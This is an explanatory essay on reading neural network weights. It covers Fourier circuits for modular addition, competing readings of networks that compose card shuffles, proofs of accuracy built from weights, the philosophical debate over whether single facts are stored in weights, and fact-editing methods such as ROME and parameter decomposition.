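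## Small networks whose weights have been read in full

Networks trained on exact mathematical tasks are the best case for reading weights learned by backpropagation. We already know what pattern to look for in their matrices, which makes them much easier to read, and the networks are often small enough to test on every possible input.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own token, so the network starts with no information that 5 comes just before 6. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, shrinking the weights slightly at each step, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

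According to their reading, the embedding places the numbers around circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The weights hold cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number a, and the later layers combine two numbers using these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each possible answer c, and give it the score

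cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 with p = 5 and k = 1, so that each number is 72 degrees further around the circle. The point for 3 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the point for 4 is (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. The result, (−0.81, 0.59), is the point for 2. The scores are:

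| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

These embedding weights are the same ten numbers as in the pentagon network. The overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 were interference there, but here the positions on the circle make the addition possible. We couldn't have told from the ten numbers alone which role they played.

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight all five equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores 1.4 and one off by 16 scores 2.6.

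The identities require multiplication, which a weighted sum can't do. An attention head can do it because it multiplies the information it moves from each token by how strongly it attends to that token. Two of the network's four heads formed products at a single frequency, while the other two mainly made the signals larger. The MLP layer then completed the identities.

### Checking the waves

Nanda and colleagues looked for circles in the weights using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers becomes a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. Random weights would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embedding had substantial components at only six, and the later layers used five of those.

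The output weights were even more regular. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the matrices between the MLP's hidden units and the answers, which gives each hidden unit 113 weights. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the full table of weights with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 percent of the variance in the unit's activation. The outgoing weights of these units also followed a wave at that frequency, so the wave's frequency, height and starting point are enough to describe all 113 weights of such a unit.

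The ablations support this reading. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its cross-entropy by 70 percent. The cross-entropy was only 0.00000024 to begin with, so the improvement is tiny, but it suggests that the remainder was noise. Restricting the hidden activations to the part outside the ten patterns raised cross-entropy to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

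The account is weakest on the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the outputs of its hidden units rather than deriving them from the weights. Replacing 433 units with their formulas raised cross-entropy by only 3 percent, so the formulas are accurate, but they don't explain how a ReLU comes to approximate them.

They then retrained the network from four other random starts:

| Network | Frequencies used |
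|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Retrained, 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Retrained, 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Retrained, 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Retrained, 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Every training run produced the same method, but mostly with different frequencies. We should expect this variation, because no frequency suits the task better than another. If we rename every number a as 3a (mod 113), all the sums remain correct, and a wave of frequency 1 in the new names has frequency 3 in the old ones. The random starting weights must therefore determine which frequencies the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the outcome as a lottery, in which training amplifies features that happened to have a good start.

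Waves in the weights also appear outside transformers and ordinary training. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in networks that process their inputs one at a time, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports them in networks trained with a different algorithm. But networks with the same waves in their embeddings can add numbers in different ways.

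### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with p = 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. In some networks, they replaced attention with a constant, so the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to place the numbers on circles and add them perfectly, using a method the researchers call the pizza.

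The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In our example with p = 5, the average for 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at an angle of 252 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum, and their average is (0.10, 0.29), at 72 degrees. The two averages lie on opposite sides of the center, on the same line through it. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, so the network only has to identify the line to find the sum.

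Doubling the angle does this, because twice 252 degrees and twice 72 degrees are both 144 degrees once we subtract full turns, and 144 degrees is the position of 2. ReLU units can approximate the doubling, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the center, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is 0.81 for 3 and 4 but only 0.31 for 0 and 2. A pair on opposite sides of the circle averages to nearly zero, so the network can hardly classify it from that circle alone. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

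Embedding weights and accuracy don't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza method, but Zhong and colleagues found other differences. They kept one circle at a time in a network with constant attention and compared its output scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula for about 75 percent. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each embedding. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, while the clock method multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The responses to changing each embedding had an average similarity of 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with normal attention.

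Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes. As attention grew stronger, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. One wide network learned the pizza even with normal attention. An explanation correct for one network can therefore be wrong for another that differs only in width.

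Many of the networks used neither method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, which the researchers left unexplained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that seemingly different solutions are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders under several divisions. The frequencies can work similarly. At k = 14, the high scores fall on answers about 8 apart, and the other frequencies narrow these down to one. If this is right, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same method. But a description this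 general lets us predict less about particular weights. To predict that 0 + 2 gets a lower score than 3 + 4, we would still need to know which version a network uses.

### Two readings of the same group network

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another. In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of network, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, to combine two shuffles into one, and they disagreed about what it had learned.

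Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. We can write a shuffle as a 5-by-5 table with a 1 wherever the card in one place moves to another, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two tables combines the shuffles. To score a candidate answer c, the network combines shuffles a and b and then undoes c:

score of c = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

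Here ρ turns a shuffle into its matrix, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. For these matrices, the trace counts the cards that end where they began, and it reaches 5 only for the right answer. The networks usually used a 4-by-4 version, whose trace is always one lower, and a 1-by-1 version that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

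Their evidence was strong by the usual standards. The traces of these two versions accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the output scores. The embedding used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the entries of one matrix and one for the single entry of the other. They could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle from the hidden activations, and removing the 4-by-4 version of it raised cross-entropy from almost zero to 7.55.

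Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no matrix multiplication except for the 1-by-1 case, where it is ordinary multiplication of +1 and −1. They argued that each hidden unit checks for a particular kind of outcome, such as whether the card in place 1 ends in place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some middle place. The second shuffle takes the card that ends in place 5 from some middle place too. If these are the same place, the answer is yes. The unit can make this comparison by adding two numbers:

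| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from the second shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match. A positive total turns the unit on, which shows that the card did *not* end in place 5. A negative total shows the same thing, but the ReLU turns it into zero, as if the places matched, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. Checking all five cards against all five places identifies the shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of all shuffles that put a given card in a given place a coset.

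Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A candidate that puts three of the five cards in the right places has a trace of 3 in the 5-by-5 version and shares three of these cosets with the right answer, so both methods give it the same score. The yes-or-no answers about cards and places are also the entries of the matrix for the combined shuffle, so recovering that matrix from the activations doesn't show that the network multiplied two matrices to get it. One of Stander and colleagues' tests also doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to zero and reversing both had no effect, but two minus signs cancel in a matrix product as well.

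Other results favor cosets over matrix multiplication, which predicts none of them. In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six objects, over 99 percent of the hidden units received inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of them received almost exactly one value per coset. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should help if each unit detects whether a total is zero, average cross-entropy fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². The outgoing weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with near zero for units for different but related cosets.

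*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both earlier accounts left out much of the internal structure, and combines them into a more complete one. The combined account fits a large fraction of the networks tested, but not all of them. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that the matrices a network uses, and how many kinds it uses, vary with its random starting weights.

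### From a reading to a proof

The dispute over shuffles suggests that a reading can pass several ablation tests and still be wrong about the network's method. A stricter check is to use the reading to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this by writing programs that calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights.

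The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The researchers read the weights of one network and found that its head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and raises the output score of whichever number it attends to. They confirmed the same pattern in the other networks.

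We could prove the accuracy without any reading by testing all 16.8 million inputs. Using the reading makes the calculation shorter but the guarantee weaker:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 141 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check the attention, copying and direct routes separately | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also use the patterns within each route | 2 million | 70.2 |
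| Also simplify the attention and direct routes | 2 million | 61.0 |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the reading leaves out. Ablating the same part may be a much less demanding test. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the head gives 40 about 53 percent of its attention and the three 39s a combined 47 percent. Copying adds roughly 22 to the score of the number attended to, so 40 scores about 1.5 higher than 39. But the direct route from the last number to the output, which is treated as noise in the reading, has entries of about 2.5. These entries rarely matter in practice, but if we know only their size, we can't rule out that they reverse the answer.

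Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful readings gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* could prove no useful bound for some of the shuffling networks, and many of these turned out not to fit its account. A failed proof can therefore expose a wrong reading, though it may also mean only that the leftover noise was too large to bound. Gross and colleagues expect this noise to be a major obstacle in larger models, because worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next.

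### Why language is harder

Stander and colleagues say their network was easier to interpret than a real model because it was small, they could test every input, and its task was well understood and had a single right answer. They also knew which mathematical patterns to look for, but still found the work difficult. With text, we can't test every input, several next words may be reasonable, and we have no theory of which patterns should appear in the weights. Even similar mathematical tasks can lack some of these advantages. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other operations in modular arithmetic have no known formula for the network's weights to match.

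The way these networks learn also favors readable weights. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorized its training pairs, in about 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually built the circular method. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it discarded most of what it had memorized and began to answer new pairs correctly. Generalizing long after fitting the training data is known as grokking. It happened here because training kept shrinking the weights, and the circular method needed smaller weights than memorizing did. Without this shrinking or something similar, the network never learned the general method.

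A language model can't discard its memorized answers in the same way. It can't use a rule to work out that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact has to stay somewhere in the weights.

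## Whether a single fact has a place in the weights

If a network has learned that Paris is the capital of France, does some part of its weights hold that fact and nothing else? Philosophers argued about this long before language models, because everyday talk about belief seems to assume that people store each fact separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) claimed in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that many networks trained by backpropagation do not store facts this way. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs.

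### What common sense assumes

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We can easily understand this, so we seem to think that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time.

We also think that one belief can affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect at the time. In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause other beliefs and actions.

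Many older models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, every proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. To remove the fact that cats have paws, we delete one node and its links, which leaves everything else unchanged. We can also check whether a search through the network activated that node.

### Networks A and B

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, for a total of 68 weights and five biases. Eight inputs encode the animal and the other eight encode the feature attributed to it. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

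"Dogs have fur" activates eight of the inputs, and "Cats have fur" activates six of the same eight. Each input feeds all four hidden units, so the two propositions share 24 of the 32 first-layer weights that each one uses. All four output weights and all five biases affect every answer. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. Neither was in its training set, so there is little reason to expect training to have stored either one in a particular place.

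Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no part of B corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks represent that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find nothing that the two sets of weights had in common as a result.

Comparing Networks A and B does not isolate the effect of the seventeenth proposition, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions might differ as much as A and B do. NETtalk's weights, for example, came out completely different in runs on identical data. Retraining Network A on its own data would have provided a control, but the paper reports no such run.

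We can add "Fish have eggs" to Network A without retraining it. In the published input codes, the ninth and tenth inputs are on for eggs and off for all 16 original propositions, so the eight weights from those two inputs have no effect on the original answers. We can make each of these weights strongly positive if it leads to a hidden unit that raises the output, and strongly negative if it leads to one that lowers it. The output for "Fish have eggs" then goes above the highest value for any proposition that A already accepts, so it exceeds 0.9. Restoring the eight weights to their original values removes the proposition.

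But the altered network will also accept "Dogs have eggs", because those eight weights make it accept any statement that something has eggs, not just "fish have eggs". The method also depends on two inputs that happened to be unused. No similar change would remove "Cats have fleas", since every input it turns on is also on for other propositions.

### From weights to beliefs

The demonstration supports the claim that a network can answer correctly about a proposition even though no single weight, bias or hidden unit represents it. It doesn't rule out that a larger pattern represents it. Ramsey and colleagues accept that there might be a hidden way of encoding propositions separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They say it is up to their critics to find one.

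To reach a conclusion about belief, they also need propositional modularity to be essential to our idea of belief, and networks like A to be correct as psychology rather than as a description of the hardware on which some other psychology runs. Their thesis is conditional on such networks being correct, which they don't argue for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that feed-forward networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, but this doesn't refute a conditional thesis.

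Finally, they need a reason to say that beliefs don't exist, rather than that we were wrong about what beliefs are like. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Stich himself later doubted this step in *Do True Believers Exist?*. He suspected that the claim that there are no beliefs has no definite truth conditions, because no correct theory of reference settles such cases.

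### Looking for the fact somewhere else

One suggestion is to look for individual facts in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each proposition produces its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing that input, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when we weren't thinking about it. The network's *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, and they see no way to say that one disposition contributed to a given answer and another did not.

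Activations may still provide the common feature that the weights of A and B lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Shea that meaning belongs to clusters of activation patterns rather than to individual patterns or units. It also cites Laakso and Cottrell, who found strongly similar activation patterns in networks of different structures trained on the same task. So networks that have learned the same thing can have measurably similar activations, though this doesn't show which weights are responsible for the similarity.

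Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that even if no separate part of a network represents a proposition, it doesn't follow that the representation has no effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with one characteristic effect, although the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be distinct in psychology even if no separate parts of the network correspond to them.

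I think this is a good defence of belief, but it offers little help in reading weights, because it would hold even if only all 73 numbers together realised "dogs have fur". The same goes for the simpler point that failing to find symbols in a network doesn't show that talk of beliefs is false. A higher-level description needs a further test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases one on causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements a higher-level account if changing the right part of the network has the effects that the account predicts.

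Andy Clark suggested a test of this kind for beliefs, in which a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Stich objects that Clouseau's belief about the train could lead him to his conclusion even if, without it, he would have remembered the hotel and concluded the same thing. The test would then wrongly rule out the train belief as a cause. Ablation has the same weakness, as in the horse network, where deleting either of two weights left the answer unchanged.

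### Spread out and still separate

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) built a small network as a counterexample to the assumption that when the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in those connections must be active too. According to Egan, the network can gain or lose a single representation even though that representation is distributed.

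An even simpler network shows how this is possible. Suppose it has two inputs, one output and no activation function, and stores two facts: the input (1, 1) should give 1, and the input (1, −1) should give 3. The first fact contributes 0.5 and 0.5 to the two weights, and the second contributes 1.5 and −1.5, so the weights are 2 and −1. Both facts contribute to each weight. But for the input (1, 1), the second fact adds 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the output, so it is idle in the sense that was supposed to be meaningless. If we subtract its contribution, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the output for (1, 1) is still 1.

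Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that none of the features in their network were both separate and distributed. One could similarly object here that the storage is local if we measure the weights along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each fact then has its own number. But anyone who says this seems to me to grant what matters for reading weights, which is that a fact can be spread over every connection and still have a place if we look along the right direction.

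The example works because the two inputs are perpendicular. If they were (1, 1) and (1, 0), storing each fact would change the answer for the other. With two weights, at most two inputs can be perpendicular to each other, and a language model has to store far more facts than any of its layers has hidden units. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring how much the facts in a real model overlap, which nobody could do in 1990.

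### MLP layers as key-value stores

A transformer's MLP layers have a structure that suits this kind of storage. Let kᵢ be the weights into hidden unit i and vᵢ the weights out of it. Leaving out biases, the layer adds this to the residual stream:

Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that each hidden unit works like an entry in a memory. If the input x matches the key kᵢ, the layer adds the value vᵢ. They picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer language model, collected the passages that activated each one most, and asked people to look for patterns. Every key had at least one pattern and the average was 3.6, so an entry usually isn't a single fact.

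In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing one fact, using a broader notion of a key. They treat the whole list of hidden activations as the key k and the matrix W that leads out of the hidden units as the memory, so Wk is the value it returns. Suppose we want the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new key k\* is the average of the hidden activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" across several contexts. Gradient descent finds the new value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Rome".

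We now need a matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys for other text and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises

‖ŴK − V‖²  subject to  Ŵk\* = v\*

It assumes that training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. If we subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ, we get

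Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and the constraint then fixes

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change is rank one, meaning that it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The matrix C, estimated from a large sample of text, keeps the change smaller for weights from hidden units that are more active on other text. Suppose there are two hidden units and one output, both weights start at 0, k\* is (1, 1), v\* is 1, and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal because the first unit is more active on other text. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. Changing both weights to 0.5 would also store the fact, but the total squared error on other answers would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

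In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has about 10 million weights, and the edit can change nearly all of them. Meng and colleagues tested it on thousands of false facts, one at a time, and compared it with fine-tuning, which is further training on the new fact:

| Measure (percent) | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: prefers the new answer | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Success on rephrased prompts | 24.7 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
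| Specificity: keeps the right answer for similar subjects | 78.1 | 40.4 | 75.4 |

Specificity means, for example, that the model still prefers Paris for other landmarks in Paris. Fine-tuning damaged many of those answers, while ROME damaged few. This result is serious evidence against the 1990 argument, because ROME's edit is close to the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find. Like the two-weight example, the edit adds a fact through a change spread over a whole matrix and leaves most neighbouring facts unchanged.

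The measures are lenient, however. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Later tests showed that specificity falls sharply when the edited subject appears in the prompt before a question about something else. For example, after a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, a sentence about the Louvre could make it output that Barack Obama came from Rome.

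### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the model stop giving the right answer, and then restored individual activations to see which ones brought it back. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect, so they concluded that these layers retrieve the fact.

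In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found, mainly on the language model GPT-J, that editing a fact doesn't work best in the layers where tracing locates it, as we would expect if the fact were stored there. Once they accounted for which layer an edit changed, the tracing result for the fact barely helped predict whether the edit would succeed. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. This makes sense in a transformer, because every layer adds to the same stream, and a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what another layer supplies. ROME shows that we can write a fact into a chosen matrix, but it doesn't show where training had put the old one.

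Deleting a fact is a harder test. Common sense requires that this be possible too, since Henry has to be able to forget about his keys. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil and colleagues used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, but the facts often survived. The researchers could still recover the deleted answers 38 percent of the time, for example by examining the model's intermediate layers.

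Edited facts also often lack the consequences that beliefs have. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would normally conclude that it is in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them, while stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a person may fail to draw an obvious conclusion, so a missing consequence doesn't prove that there is no belief. But frequent failures suggest that ROME often changes what the model says about a subject in certain contexts, rather than a single stored fact that the model uses in all its reasoning about the subject.

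### Many edits in a row

If facts were stored fully separately, a thousand edits would do no more harm to other facts than one edit. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited repeatedly with ROME first forgot earlier edits and other facts gradually, then collapsed suddenly. They traced some of the sudden collapses to ROME's original code, which used two slightly different keys in the same formula. Correcting this error prevented those collapses, so they are not evidence about how models store facts. The gradual damage is better evidence, because overlapping keys would produce it.

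*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that even the results for single edits were inflated. Earlier tests usually gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest, so one wrong token could not lead to another. When Wanli Yang and colleagues made models answer questions without this help, the success rate fell from about 96 percent to 38.5 percent. The methods they tested also failed badly within 1,000 successive edits.

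AlphaEdit, another method from 2025, is designed to make the keys behave as if they were perpendicular. Before adding a change to the matrix, it removes the part that would affect a large sample of existing keys. In the two-weight example, this would mean storing each new fact only along a direction that the old facts don't use. Models kept their general abilities through far more edits with AlphaEdit than with earlier methods. A real layer has few completely unused directions, so AlphaEdit also treats the least used ones as free, and there is a limit to how many facts will fit. These results therefore support Ramsey and colleagues' claim that storage is shared, but not their claim that it makes no sense to ask what one fact contributes.

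There is also evidence that facts as a group are partly separate from other abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues sorted directions in the weights by curvature, which measures how quickly the error rises as the weights move along a direction. A direction that helps with many inputs has high average curvature. One that matters for a single memorised passage has high curvature for that passage but a low average, because it affects almost no other inputs.

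Removing the low-curvature directions made language models recite far less of their training text. It also made them worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage included in the prompt. If every weight served every ability equally, the removal would not have harmed some abilities and spared others. But the procedure removes many facts at once, so it cannot delete a model's knowledge of France's capital and keep its knowledge of Italy's.

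## Splitting the weights into simpler parts

To delete what a model knows about France and keep what it knows about Italy, we would need smaller parts than the groups of directions that Merullo and colleagues removed. Parameter decomposition uses optimisation to find such parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many hidden units in several layers, so no single weight holds it. But we can write all the network's weights as one long list of numbers, then split that list into a sum of lists of the same length, one of which represents the fact. Subtracting the fact's list changes the output on text that depends on the fact, and should make no difference on other text.

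### Rank-one subcomponents

Later versions of the method split each weight matrix separately:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, like the change ROME makes, and researchers call it a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output, so it reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u. Δ is the difference between the original weight matrix and the sum of the subcomponents.

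Unlike a singular value decomposition, this sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. The pentagon network's matrix has two rows and five columns, so its singular value decomposition has at most two terms. We can instead split it into five subcomponents, each with one feature's column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is on, its subcomponent alone gives the same output as the whole network, 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. Adding back any of the other four doesn't change the output. Each subcomponent belongs to one feature, while a single weight in this network affects how its feature interacts with all five.

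But the features still interfere. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network wrongly returns 0.31 for feature 2. Removing feature 2's subcomponent would correct that mistake, but the aim is to reproduce what the network does, mistakes included. So we need the subcomponent for this input, even though feature 2 is off.

### Four requirements

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues set four requirements for a good one:

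1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. We can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network would count as a single part. The demand for removal in any combination is less obvious, since it might seem enough to remove all the unneeded parts together. Suppose three parts A, B and C contribute 1, 3 and −3 to an output:

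| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | −2 |

On this input, B and C each have a large effect that the other cancels, so the network needs both. If we only try removing them together, we will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The mistake would show up when we combined descriptions of different inputs. Suppose a second input needs A and B. If we describe the first input with A alone, merging the two descriptions keeps both A and B, and the output for the first input becomes 4. Requiring that parts be removable in any combination prevents this, so explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of many.

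It also rules out a kind of lookup table. For each training text, we could invent a small set of weights that gives the right output on that text and mark it as needed nowhere else. A final part, marked as never needed, would make the parts add up to the network's weights. This decomposition uses only one part per text, but Braun and colleagues point out that we could build it without looking inside the network. The decomposition fails because putting back the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

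### From gradients to random removal

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Its components are full-sized, meaning that each one contains a value for every weight in the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network with only those. Training reduces three losses:

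- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components.
- The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output from the top k components.
- The simplicity loss adds up σᵖ over the singular values σ of the active components, with p between 0 and 1.

The simplicity loss favors components of low rank. With p = 0.5, for example, the loss is 1 for a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0, and 1.41 for one with values of 0.5 and 0.5.

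Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks where they knew in advance what the parts should be. In the pentagon network, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but they were only 89 percent as long. In a larger version, with 40 features and 10 hidden units, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94 percent. The researchers suspect the components were shorter because each had also learned a little of the others to reproduce the interference between features.

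A second toy network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units, so the functions had to share units. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also computed part of a second function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output as long as those for the active inputs remained. A third network split the 50 hidden units between two layers. The components correctly spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

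*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three obstacles to using this method on larger networks. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose k in advance, and the method works only if k is about right. Gradients are often a poor estimate of what removing a component would do, because they measure the effect of a tiny change. For example, a unit on the flat part of its S-shaped curve has almost no gradient, even if removing one of its inputs would switch it off.

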